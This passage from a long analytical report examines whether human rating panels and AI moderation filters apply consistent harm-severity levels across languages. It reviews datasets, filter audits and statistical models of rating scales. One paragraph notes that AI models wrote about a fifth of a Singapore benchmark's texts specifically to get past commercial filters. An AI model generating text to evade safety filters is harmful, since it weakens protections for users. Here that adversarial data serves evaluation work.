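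Some raters may also be reluctant to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues report that raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the East Asian group. It seems unlikely that people in Vietnam and Japan understood English-language internet arguments better than Canadians did, so some of them may have guessed. The researchers could remove only the answers of people who said they didn't understand.

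DIVE offers better evidence that norms matter, because its raters answered two questions on the same scale. One asked how harmful an image was to the rater, and the other asked how harmful others would find it. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater on the first question, but only a 53% chance on the second. A fixed tendency to pick high numbers should have affected both answers about equally, so part of the gap on the first question probably reflects how raters felt about the images.

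Regions in D3CODE also sometimes disagree about which of two comments is offensive. Most raters in the Arab countries and North America found a comment about adultery and God's law offensive, but did not find a comment mocking Christian supporters of Donald Trump offensive. Most raters in Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa judged the opposite. If everyone perceived the two comments alike, differences in response style could not systematically produce this reversal, and changing the threshold could not remove it. But as few as three people may have decided each region's verdict, and Davani and colleagues picked these comments from more than 4,500 because raters disagreed about them so strongly, so some of the reversal may be due to chance.

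## Do native speakers give the same text the same level in each language?

Native speakers usually don give the same text the same level of overall toxicity in each language. When panels of native speakers graded versions of the same texts on five levels, they chose the same level as an English panel only 45.7% of the time. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from language or culture, because there was no second English panel to show how often two groups of English speakers would disagree.

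### One set of texts, many panels

The texts and labels come from the dataset in *RTP-LX*, by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Microsoft. They started with 1,000 English prompts, each the beginning of a sentence. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, an older collection of nearly 100,000 toxic sentences from Reddit. Half are openly toxic, and the other half are milder but had toxic endings in the original.

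One professional translator per language then adapted the prompts. The translators had to preserve the intent, but De Wynter and colleagues encouraged them to replace American references with local ones, such as George Washington with Toussaint Louverture in Haitian French. The researchers don't know how many prompts changed in this way. Many references, such as those to Donald Trump, needed no replacement.

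The team also collected 50 to 100 prompts per language that were hard to translate into English, contained no profanity and could lead to something a native speaker would find offensive. In Thailand, where criticising the royal family can be a crime, a question about what a monarch does can qualify. For Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, the team drew partly on existing datasets.

Three professional annotators per language, none of them the translator, rated every prompt. They graded overall toxicity on five levels and seven specific harms on three. De Wynter and colleagues worded the levels roughly as follows:

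| Level | Toxicity | Each of the seven specific harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Absent |
| 2 | Slightly toxic | Could offend in some situations |
| 3 | Toxic | Explicitly harmful |
| 4 | Very toxic | – |
| 5 | Extremely toxic | – |

The specific harms are bias, identity attacks, insults, microaggressions, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Their middle level is for text whose harmfulness depends on context, rather than text that is moderately harmful. The "controversial" class in Qwen3Guard is similar.

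Annotators who were unsure could consult a shared list of values, which favoured tolerance, fairness and avoiding harm over loyalty to any party, religion or economic system. This probably made the panels more alike than ordinary users in the same countries would be.

The average weighted kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.62 (± 0.2). But this measures agreement within each language, so panels for different languages could still use different cut-points between severity levels.

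### 7,400 comparisons with English

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, compared the panels with each other. Their benchmark, which is for models that return a probability for each possible answer, includes 200 of the adapted prompts in each of 38 locales. They used the median of the three annotators' levels as each panel's label for a prompt, then compared the labels from the other 37 locales with the English ones, which gave 37 × 200 = 7,400 pairs.

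| Harm | Levels | Same level as English | Average difference from English | Pairs that a threshold would split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 5 | 45.7% | −0.27 | 18–26% |
| Insult | 3 | 65.5% | +0.08 | 25% |
| Bias | 3 | 72.9% | +0.07 | 20% |
| Identity attack | 3 | 74.0% | +0.09 | 19% |
| Violence | 3 | 86.4% | +0.09 | 10% |
| Microaggression | 3 | 89.6% | +0.15 | 8% |
| Sexual content | 3 | 89.7% | +0.07 | 7% |
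| Self-harm | 3 | 97.6% | +0.03 | 2% |

The last column, calculated from Šuppa and Kopčan's figures, shows how often a filter would block a text under one panel's label and allow it under the other's, averaged over all possible thresholds. Two labels that are one level apart fall on opposite sides of one threshold, and labels two levels apart fall on opposite sides of two. The formula is therefore

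share of pairs split = average gap in levels, ignoring direction ÷ number of possible thresholds.

For toxicity, 37.6% of pairs differed by one level and 16.7% by two or more. If none differed by more than two, the average difference would be 18% of the four-level maximum, or (0.376 + 2 × 0.167) ÷ 4. If the 16.7% all differed by four levels, it would be 26%.

Toxicity has by far the fewest exact matches, but it also has more levels to disagree about. A filter for insults would treat the two versions of a text differently about as often as a filter for toxicity would. In 14.9% of pairs, one panel found no insult and the other found an explicit one.

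The share of toxicity labels that matched the English ones also varied by locale, from 23% for Slovak to 58% for Brazilian Portuguese. Slovak isn't among the 28 languages in de Wynter and colleagues' paper, so its panel may have worked under somewhat different conditions.

### Why self-harm matches so often

The 97.6% agreement on self-harm is weak evidence that the panels judge it the same way, because panels can easily agree on a harm that almost never occurs. If two panels each marked a random 1.2% of prompts as self-harm, without reading them, their labels would still match on about 97.6% of prompts.

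De Wynter and colleagues warn about the same problem when they test AI models as raters. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, matched the human labels more often than any other language model they tested, but it came second to last on weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

In more than four-fifths of the mismatches, the local panel gave the higher level. This suggests that the English panel found very little self-harm, because if it put nearly every prompt on the lowest level, another panel could differ on those prompts only by going higher.

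The pattern is even clearer for microaggressions. The average gap, ignoring direction, is 0.152 levels, and the local panels' levels were also 0.152 higher on average, so the local panel gave the higher level in almost every mismatch. The simplest explanation is that the English panel found no microaggressions in any of the 200 prompts. If so, 89.6% is the share of pairs in which the local panel also found none, which is not evidence that the panels recognise the same things as microaggressions.

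A more useful figure would be the agreement among pairs in which at least one panel saw self-harm. It could be low even though overall agreement is 97.6%, and it can't be calculated from the published totals.

The prompts may also lack the self-harm content that most concerns chatbot operators. *SalamahBench* (2026), discussing the Arabic part of RTP-LX, notes that many of the Reddit prompts are conversational and implicitly toxic, and that the dataset may underrepresent explicit requests for harmful actions. High agreement on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that panels would give the same level to a request for suicide instructions.

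### Why the panels might disagree

The translation may have changed how harmful the text was. A single translator chose the tone of all the adapted prompts in a language, so a translator who softened swear words would have made many prompts less toxic. A multilingual list of toxic words matched 10% of the Japanese prompts and 46% of the Thai ones, but the list may be more complete for some languages than others, so this doesn't show that the Japanese prompts are milder.

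*Aya Model* (2024) reports a similar experiment that used a classifier's toxicity scores. English prompts that the classifier had scored as non-toxic were translated, and the share it then scored as toxic was about 5% higher in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. Either the translations were harsher in those four languages, or the classifier was stricter. Finding out which would require native speakers to rate the translations.

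Panels could also disagree because local norms differ. A remark about religion may be more offensive in one country than in another, even if the translation is perfect. Locally written prompts are the most likely to reveal such differences, but the comparison leaves them out because they have no English version. It may therefore understate how much norms matter.

The panels may also have used the levels differently. De Wynter and colleagues didn't describe what separates "toxic" from "very toxic", so annotators had to decide for themselves. The local panels rated toxicity lower than the English panel did but rated the seven specific harms slightly higher, so a general preference for low numbers can't explain the results. The local and English panels may have had different ideas of how much a specific harm, such as an insult, should add to overall toxicity. The guidelines call toxicity a holistic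 judgement and include no instructions for combining the harms.

Finally, the English panel may have been unusual. All 7,400 pairs use the same 200 English labels, which came from three people. If those three were strict about toxicity and rarely noticed microaggressions, every other locale would seem lenient about toxicity and strict about microaggressions.

A panel of three is small enough for one person's strictness to shift its average noticeably. Suppose annotators in the same country differ in strictness with a standard deviation of half a level. The average strictness of three-person panels would then have a standard deviation of about 0.3 levels (0.5 ÷ √3). The English panel was 0.27 levels above the others on toxicity, and a gap of that size could easily come from which annotators were on each panel. Šuppa and Kopčan note that differences between locales in RTP-LX include differences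 between annotator pools.

### How often would two English panels disagree?

Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from changing the language requires knowing how often two panels disagree in the same language. If a second English panel matched the first on 90% of toxicity labels, 45.7% agreement across languages would show that changing the language made a large difference. If the second panel matched on only 50%, most of the disagreement would be ordinary variation between panels.

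A simplified calculation shows how wide the range of plausible baselines is. Suppose every text has a usual level, and each annotator picks either that level or the next one up. The panel's label is the median of three annotators' choices.

| Chance that an annotator picks the usual level | Chance that the panel does | Chance that two such panels match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% | 81% |
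| 70% | 78% | 66% |
| 60% | 65% | 54% |

In the last row, two panels of people with identical habits, reading the same texts, agree only 54% of the time. The kappa of 0.62 is an average across all the languages and harms, so it doesn't show which row is closest to the truth for English toxicity labels.

The existing data has only three annotators per locale, too few to form a second English panel. But the released dataset includes each annotator's own labels, so researchers could compare how often two English annotators choose the same toxicity level with how often an English and a Slovak annotator do. This would take very little work. It wouldn't separate the effects of translation from those of norms, but it would show whether English and Slovak annotators disagree with each other much more than English annotators disagree among themselves.

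### The same memes in five countries

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) does include a baseline. The researchers produced versions of 300 captioned memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Google Translate drafted each translation, and two native speakers checked it. The researchers kept the pictures the same and excluded captions with wordplay, which is hard to translate. Their versions are therefore probably closer to one another than those in RTP-LX, whose translators could change the references.

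At least five native speakers from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled each meme in their own language as hate speech or not, and the majority decided their country's label. On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of memes. The researchers then drew random groups of five labels from all the countries combined, as Lee and colleagues did with English posts, and these groups agreed on 79% of memes. Seven of the ten pairs of countries agreed significantly less often than the random groups, the exceptions being Germany's pairs with the United States, Mexico and China.

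By this measure, nationality accounts for about five percentage points of disagreement, while random groups disagree on 21% of memes. But the random groups mix people from all five countries, so some of their disagreement is cultural too. Two groups of Americans would probably agree on more than 79% of memes, so the true effect of nationality is probably larger than five points.

Differences in how readily people call something hateful explain only part of the disagreement. The American panel labelled 51% of memes as hate speech and the Indian panel 60%, and the two disagreed on 33%. Indians alone therefore considered about 21% of the memes hateful, and Americans alone about 12%. If the panels had differed only in how readily they called a meme hateful, there would have been no memes that only the Americans considered hateful. Some of the disagreement must reflect noise or different views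 of which memes are worse.

One meme has a caption about arriving just in time for New Year in Cologne, and only the German panel considered it hateful. Hundreds of people reported sexual offences committed in Cologne on New Year's Eve in 2015, which set off a bitter argument about refugees in Germany. The caption is easy to translate, but someone who has never heard of these events can't see what the joke implies.

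Disagreement also depended on the subject. Countries agreed on 78% of memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on just 42% of the memes about transgender people. That category probably contains only about 20 memes, so the 61% and 42% figures are rough.

Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why people in the two countries disagreed. About 85% of the reasons they gave were cultural, such as different social norms or a stereotype that exists in only one of the countries. Language errors made up 5.2% and ambiguity 10.3%. This suggests that translation was not the main problem, but the 85% figure probably exaggerates the role of culture. The participants knew there had been a disagreement, and people can usually think of a cultural explanation even for one that arose by chance.

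Multi3Hate shows that native speakers of different languages can reach different verdicts on closely matched material more often than chance would explain. Its labels are yes or no, so they can't show whether "medium" and "high" start at the same severity in each language.

### Separate scales for danger and offence

People from different countries may give the same text different levels partly because they are grading different things. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, reduce this problem by using one scale from 1 to 5 for safety and another for cultural appropriateness. Their benchmark has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Most prompts combine a short question with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. Advice to give the clock is safe but inappropriate in Chinese culture, where the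 phrase for giving someone a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. On a single scale of harm, some raters might count the offence as harm while others rated the advice harmless.

Even with separate scales, a level can mean different things in different places. Raters judge safety by the laws and norms of their own locale, so advice to pack an e-cigarette can be unsafe in Singapore, which bans importing them, and safe in a country that allows them. This helps an operator who wants to respect local law, but it is a problem for one who wants to block equally dangerous advice everywhere.

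Three local raters judged each AI model's response to a prompt. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.91 and 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore, and mostly between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean ones. Language may not be the reason for this gap, because a contractor supplied the raters for the English prompts, while members of the research team rated the Korean ones.

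These figures also measure agreement within each locale, and it is hard to use the data to compare a 3 in Singapore with a 3 in Bangladesh. Regional teams wrote their own prompts, and less than 1% of the pairs of text and picture appear in more than one locale. Parrish and colleagues urge caution about comparing locales, partly because the teams combined their ratings differently.

Agreement on severity may also look higher than it is. When a rater called a response safe or appropriate and left its severity blank, the researchers' software filled in the lowest level. This is reasonable because a safe response has no danger to grade, but it can change alpha a lot.

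Suppose two raters judge 100 responses. Both call the same 90 safe and leave the severity blank. For the other ten, one rater gives five 4s and five 5s, and the other gives six 4s and four 5s. They choose the same level for only five of the ten. Alpha for those ten is 0.04, so the raters agree barely better than chance about how severe the unsafe responses are. If the software fills in a 1 for each of the 90 safe responses, alpha rises to 0.997.

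The higher figure reflects the raters' agreement in this example about which responses are safe, but it obscures their disagreement about severity, which matters to an operator choosing between thresholds of 4 and 5. Filling in the blanks can also lower alpha. If one rater calls a response safe and another gives it a 5, the filled-in 1 adds a large disagreement that the blank would have left out. In Bangladesh and Singapore, where raters rarely disagreed about whether a response was safe, filling in the blanks is more likely to have raised the figures. Calculating alpha only for responses that every rater called unsafe would show how well they agreed on severity.

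## Does one threshold block comparable content in every language?

One threshold does not reliably block comparable content in every language. Auditors have found filters that treat versions of the same text very differently across languages, even with the same settings. Most of these audits test only whether a filter flags a text at all, so they provide little evidence on whether "medium" starts at the same severity in each language.

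### What an audit can measure

A filter might block a threat in English but allow a Brazilian Portuguese translation. The conclusion an auditor can draw depends on what they compare.

The simplest test compares flag rates on aligned items, which are versions of the same source text in several languages. Aligned items largely rule out harsher content as the reason for a gap, although a translator may have softened a threat. But flag rates don't show which decisions were wrong. Equal rates also don't show that the filter blocks comparable content, because it could block 10% of the texts in both languages but a different 10% in each.

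The auditor can also give every version the same label, usually the one raters gave the source text, and count the filter's errors in each language. If the label is "harmful", letting the Portuguese threat through counts as an error. This method separates missed harm from false alarms, but it assumes that the label is right in every language, and native speakers often assign different severity levels to versions of the same text.

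If Brazilian raters consider the translated threat harmless, the filter was right to allow it when judged by local labels. Local labels can test whether a filter suits the people who will read the text, but not whether it blocks equally severe content in every language. If a threat must be more severe for Brazilian raters to call it harmful than for American raters, a filter that matches both groups perfectly makes no errors by local labels but has a different severity threshold in each language.

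### German tweets on the Perspective API

One of the largest mismatches on aligned items involves the Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores comments from 0 to 1 by how likely people are to perceive them as toxic, so the score measures confidence rather than severity.

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in September 2022 to score about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and about 0.023 elsewhere. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English in late 2023 and scored both versions. In a random sample of 10,000, the German version scored higher by a median of 0.085. At a threshold of 0.7, which Perspective recommended, a platform would have removed roughly ten times as many tweets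 in German as in English.

A median shift of 0.085 is compatible with a tenfold difference in removals. The median describes a typical tweet, which scores far below 0.7, but the number of removals depends on the few tweets with the highest scores. The median shift is a poor guide to how much those scores shift.

Two checks make it unlikely that the English scores were lower mainly because machine translation toned down the insults. Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones.

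Scores from the German-speaking countries also clustered at particular values. The ten most common, rounded to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the total, while scores elsewhere were spread smoothly. Raising the German threshold would therefore have only partly fixed the problem, because no threshold can separate two tweets with the same score.

Nogara and colleagues also conclude that the bias was worse for more toxic tweets, because a tweet's German score correlated at 0.9 with the gap between its German and English scores. This is weak evidence, because they calculated the gap from the German score. The correlation would have been 0.71 even if the German and English scores had been uncorrelated but equally variable.

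Nobody labelled the tweets, so the audit shows unequal treatment but not how many errors there were. The German scores were probably at fault, though, since German was the outlier.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the model behind the service changed over the years without version numbers or disclosure. The German scores may therefore have improved or worsened since 2023, so the audit may not describe the service in its final months.

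### Thirteen filters in Singapore's languages

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, used shared labels to test 13 filters on RabakBench, the Singapore benchmark described earlier. It has 1,341 texts in each of four languages, and 76.6% of them count as unsafe, judging by the Singlish versions. For each language, the researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

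F1 = 2 × harmful items flagged ÷ (all items flagged + all harmful items)

They multiply it by 100, so a perfect filter scores 100. This table gives the results for six of the filters.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
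| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

Amazon's filter must have caught at least about half of the unsafe texts in Singlish, but its score of 0.6 in Chinese means that it caught only about 3 of more than 1,000. One possible reason is that Chua and colleagues, who ran every filter with its default settings, used Amazon's Classic tier, which doesn't cover Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Whatever the reason, an operator who ran the filter with the same settings on a Chinese forum would have had almost no protection.

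Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scored 73.6 in Chinese, one of the eight languages Microsoft trained it on, and averaged about 64 in the other three languages tested. The gap between languages also depended on the kind of harm. The service scored about the same for insults in Singlish (44.0) and Chinese (44.7), but for violence it scored 65.2 in Singlish and 54.2 in Chinese. A single correction for Chinese is therefore unlikely to suit every category.

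High scores also need careful interpretation. Because most of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would score about 87, higher than any of the 13 systems averaged. Llama Guard 4 scored higher in Tamil than in Singlish, but F1 alone doesn't show whether it recognises harm better in Tamil or just flags more Tamil texts. Qwen3Guard scored higher partly because the researchers counted its "controversial" class as unsafe.

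Most of the published confidence intervals are about 0.1 points either way, which is far too narrow for 1,341 texts. The true margin is probably 2 or 3 points, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

Bad machine translation explains some of the poor results in Tamil. On a scale from 1 to 5, language experts rated the Tamil translations 2.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for Chinese and 4.1 for Malay. But translation can't be the main reason for filter scores of 0.6 or 2.3, since other filters did far better on the same Tamil texts.

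AI models wrote about a fifth of the texts, in Singlish, to get past particular filters, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's. These texts probably lowered those companies' Singlish scores, and some of the tricks may not have worked after translation. If so, the benchmark understates how much worse Amazon's filter is in the other languages.

Some of the shared labels are questionable. Chua and colleagues explain that Singaporeans recognise "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) as a way of venting frustration, and criticise filters for treating it as self-harm. Yet the instructions for the models that labelled the texts give a sentence containing that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. The instructions also classify swearing about a long queue as misconduct, so a filter that lets such a complaint through is scored as having missed harm. These labels probably affect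 the overall scores more than they affect the gaps between languages, because they are the same in all four languages.

The audit does not test severity levels. Where a filter returned a probability, Chua and colleagues flagged every text that scored 0.5 or higher. A poor result in Malay could therefore mean that the filter doesn't recognise harm in Malay, or that it ranks Malay texts well but gives them all lower scores. Moving the threshold could fix only the second problem. Testing the levels would require running the aligned texts at each severity setting and checking at which setting the filter starts to block each version.

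### Similar F1 scores can hide different thresholds

Developers of guard models often report similar F1 scores across languages as a sign of consistency. But filters with very different thresholds can have the same F1. Suppose a filter grades 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts in languages A and B:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts blocked | 92 | 72 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 38 | 8 |
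| Flag rate | 65% | 40% |
| Precision | 71% | 90% |
| Recall | 92% | 72% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The filter might rank the texts identically in both languages and differ only in its threshold. In A, it blocks 50 borderline texts that it allows in B. Of these texts, 20 are harmful and 30 are harmless. Here, blocking the harmful texts raises F1 by as much as blocking the harmless ones lowers it.

This follows from how F1 is calculated. Blocking an extra band of texts, whatever its size, leaves F1 unchanged if the share of harmful texts in the band is half of F1. With an F1 of 0.80, that share is 40%. Borderline texts are likely to be a mixture of harmful and harmless, so F1 can change very little as the threshold moves through them, even though this is where the choice of threshold matters most.

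*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for ten Indian languages and English. Its F1 for prompts ranges only from 0.872 in Tamil to 0.891 in English. This is a weighted F1, which averages the scores for harmful and harmless texts, but it has a similar weakness. With 100 texts of each kind, a filter that misses 10 harmful texts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones has the same weighted F1 as one that misses 20 and wrongly flags 10, although the first flags 55% of all the texts and the second flags 45%.

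The test texts were machine translations that kept their original labels. The narrow range is good evidence that the model works in all 11 languages, but it doesn't show whether Tamil speakers would agree with the labels. The table above shows why similar F1 scores for prompts and responses don't establish that the model's threshold is well calibrated. Bramhecha and colleagues draw that conclusion from average F1 scores of 0.880 for prompts and 0.885 for responses.

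They also report that the model never flagged a safe prompt from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, but passed 41% of the unsafe ones. A false-alarm rate is the right kind of evidence, but this one appears to rest on a single prompt. The published percentages fit exactly if the model flagged 263 of 449 prompts labelled unsafe and passed the only prompt labelled safe. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, so most of them were probably mislabelled as unsafe, and neither figure can be trusted.

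*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained in 12 languages. On one benchmark, its F1 for prompts ranges from 0.781 in Thai to 0.846 in English, and on another, a related average ranges from 0.689 in Korean to 0.741 in Chinese. Singh and colleagues call this consistent. They don't report false-alarm rates or flag rates by language, so an operator can't tell whether the model scores lower in Thai because it misses more harm or because it blocks more harmless text. The operator would need a stricter threshold for Thai in the first case and a more lenient one in the second.

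### Applying an English threshold elsewhere

Šuppa and Kopčan tested what happens when an operator chooses a threshold in English and uses it in other languages. The models in their XDecideBench return probabilities, so an application can accept an answer whose probability meets the threshold and otherwise hold back, for instance by asking a person.

For each model, they used 250 English decisions per task to find the confidence threshold at which 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. They applied this threshold to new items in 12 languages. In one task, XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, MASSIVE, it decides which of 60 things a user wants, such as setting an alarm.

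On XNLI, the threshold worked in English, where 2.3% to 5.1% of accepted answers were wrong. In German and French, the error rate was 7.8% to 12.4% for all six models that the researchers could assess. It was higher still in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu as a group, where one model averaged 22.4%. An exploratory repeat on new items gave error rates of 8.4% to 13.2% in German and French. Both are among the best-resourced languages on the web, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training data.

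On MASSIVE, errors mostly stayed near 5%, but the models were confident about fewer answers. One model, Jev, accepted 46.8% of its answers in English and 10.8% in Swahili. The same procedure therefore let through more errors on the other task but left the models undecided more often on MASSIVE.

Neither task involves harm, and the thresholds apply to confidence rather than severity, so the experiment can't show where "medium" violence begins in German. It is more relevant to filters that block on confidence alone, such as OpenAI's moderation scores and Amazon's filter strengths. If a filter's confidence drops in Swahili as Jev's did, a threshold chosen in English will let through more harmful Swahili text. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because it varied widely between these two tasks, and because a harm filter acts only when its confidence that a text is harmful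 is high, while these models could accept any answer.

The benchmark also includes a harm test with local labels. Ten commercially hosted models predicted the levels of toxicity and other harms that local panels had given to the RTP-LX prompts in 38 locales. Šuppa and Kopčan compared them with a baseline that ignores the text and always predicts the usual mix of levels in that locale. Only four models beat the baseline, and the best had a squared error just 7% lower than the baseline's. This measure penalises overconfidence as well as error, so some of the models may still rank the texts sensibly, but none could simply replace a local panel in deciding a text's level.

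### The subject matters as well as the language

Even within one language, a threshold can be too strict for some kinds of speech and too lenient for others. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used four existing datasets to send over five million queries to five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Jigsaw. The kinds of speech they studied include implicit hate, which uses no slurs or threats; counter-speech, which answers hateful remarks; and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

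All five services missed implicit hate, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. Some of these services have since changed. The audit covered an OpenAI model from August 2023 and Microsoft's older Content Moderator, rather than the Microsoft service that grades severity.

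Moving the threshold can't fix both kinds of error at once, because lowering it would catch more implicit hate but also block more people who are arguing against hate.

Reliance on particular words could also make languages hard to compare. A filter may have learned many such words in English but few in Malay, or it may treat a neutral word for a minority as a sign of harm in only one of the two languages. An operator could then see similar overall flag rates even though the filter over-blocks texts about one group in English and a different group in Malay. Detecting this would require aligned texts about each group, with results for each combination of group and language.

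### When an AI model supplies the labels

Auditors who can't find enough native speakers may use an AI model to label which texts are harmful. But that model's threshold for labeling a text harmful can also vary with the language.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used GPT-4o to score AI models' responses to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. To check these labels, they machine-translated some of the responses into English and had GPT-4o score them again with the same instructions. The responses came from two experiments, one with requests in Igbo or Swahili and one with English requests that the model had to answer in Igbo or Swahili.

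| Responses | Harmful in the original | Harmful in English translation | Changed to harmful | Changed to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 in Igbo, request in Igbo | 46.6% | 57.1% | 31 | 14 |
| 148 in Swahili, request in Swahili | 51.4% | 58.8% | 18 | 7 |
| 169 in Igbo, request in English | 47.9% | 57.4% | 20 | 4 |
| 171 in Swahili, request in English | 49.7% | 49.1% | 8 | 9 |

Translation made Igbo responses look more harmful in both experiments, by about 10 percentage points. It did the same for Swahili in only one. These three shifts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lao and Haitian Creole, which had smaller samples, shifted in the same direction, but not significantly.

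GPT-4o may fail to recognise some harmful content in Igbo, or the translation software may turn clumsy Igbo into fluent English instructions that really are more useful to a criminal. Native speakers checked GPT-4o's labels in English, Chinese and Hindi but not in Igbo or Swahili, so it's unclear which label is usually right. The choice of translation software also matters. When Nawal and colleagues added a second translation program, the original and both translations received the same label for only 60.3% of the Igbo responses to Igbo requests.

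Most of the instability seems to be near the middle of the scale. When Nawal and colleagues counted only scores of 4 or more as harmful, the labels before and after translation matched for 89.9% to 94.6% of responses, compared with 72.4% to 90.1% at the original threshold. Some of this increase may be because fewer responses score 4 or more, which could make labels more likely to match by chance.

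Changing the judge model also changes the results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled fewer responses harmful than GPT-4o did in all four of the lower-resource languages, and their labels matched on 72.7% to 86.4% of responses. Two auditors using different judges could therefore report quite different miss rates for the same filter on the same texts.

A weakness shared by the filter and the model that labels the texts would be harder to notice. If the filter allows a harmful Igbo text and the labelling model also misses the harm, the audit counts the filter's decision as correct. The filter would then look most accurate on the texts that neither model understands.

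## How can one test whether two groups share a scale?

To find out whether two groups place their cut-points at the same underlying severity, researchers choose items that they assume mean the same to everyone, have both groups rate them, and measure each group's cut-points against those items. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the items.

### The ordered-response model

The usual model describes how a single rating comes about. An item has an underlying severity, s. A rater perceives that severity with some random error and picks the level whose range it falls into. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation (or spread) of w, and level k begins at the cut-point c_k, then

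P(level k or higher) = Φ((s − c_k) ÷ w),

where Φ again gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The probability of exactly level k is this figure minus the probability of level k + 1 or higher.

For example, if low, medium and high begin at 0, 1 and 2, with a spread of 0.5, a threat with severity 1.2 has a 99.2% chance of being rated at least low, a 65.5% chance of being rated at least medium and a 5.5% chance of being rated high. So 0.8% of raters would call it safe, 33.6% low, 60.1% medium and 5.5% high, even though they all have the same cut-points.

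Mishra and colleagues allow each rater their own perception of severity. The basic ordered-response model is stricter and assumes that, apart from random error, everyone perceives the same severity and groups differ only in their cut-points and spread.

### What a mismatch looks like in the ratings

This table gives the chance that a rater in group B rates an item medium or higher, for three items of increasing severity. In group A, medium starts at 1.0 and the spread is 0.5.

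| How group B differs from group A | Severity 0.2 | Severity 1.0 | Severity 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 5.5% | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Medium starts at 1.5 | 0.5% | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| The spread is 1.0 | 21.2% | 50.0% | 78.8% |
| The middle item means something milder in B (severity 0.5) | 5.5% | 15.9% | 94.5% |

A later cut-point lowers every figure. A wider spread pulls the figures towards 50%, so raters flag more mild items and fewer severe ones. A change in one item's meaning affects only that item's figure. A single item is never enough to identify the cause, because a later cut-point and a milder meaning both produce 15.9% in the middle column.

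All three are forms of differential item functioning (DIF). The term comes from educational testing, where a question has DIF if equally able students from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In severity ratings, a whole scale has DIF if raters in two languages assign different levels to equally severe texts. A single text has DIF if two panels rate it differently even after researchers adjust for how strict each panel is overall.

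DIF is uniform if it shifts the whole curve sideways, so that one group is less likely to choose "medium or higher" at every severity. It is non-uniform if it changes the slope, so that the gap between the groups grows, shrinks or reverses as severity rises. Moving a threshold can correct uniform DIF but not non-uniform DIF.

Cut-points can also shift one at a time. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) found this outside the field of harm. It surveyed users of a dating app, in Russian or English, about AI agents that chat on people's behalf, and fitted a graded response model, which replaces the normal curve above with a similar logistic one. On two of seven questions, the lowest cut-point was higher in English, so people who answered in English were more likely to choose answers such as "strange and frightening" than equally receptive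 people who answered in Russian.

When the researchers let these cut-points differ, the English group was 0.20 standard deviations more receptive to other people's agents. With shared cut-points, the two effects had nearly cancelled out, leaving a difference of 0.07. But only 232 people filled in the English form, and the 0.20 depends almost entirely on one question, the only one of the three about other people's agents that kept the same cut-points in both languages.

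### Why the test needs anchor items

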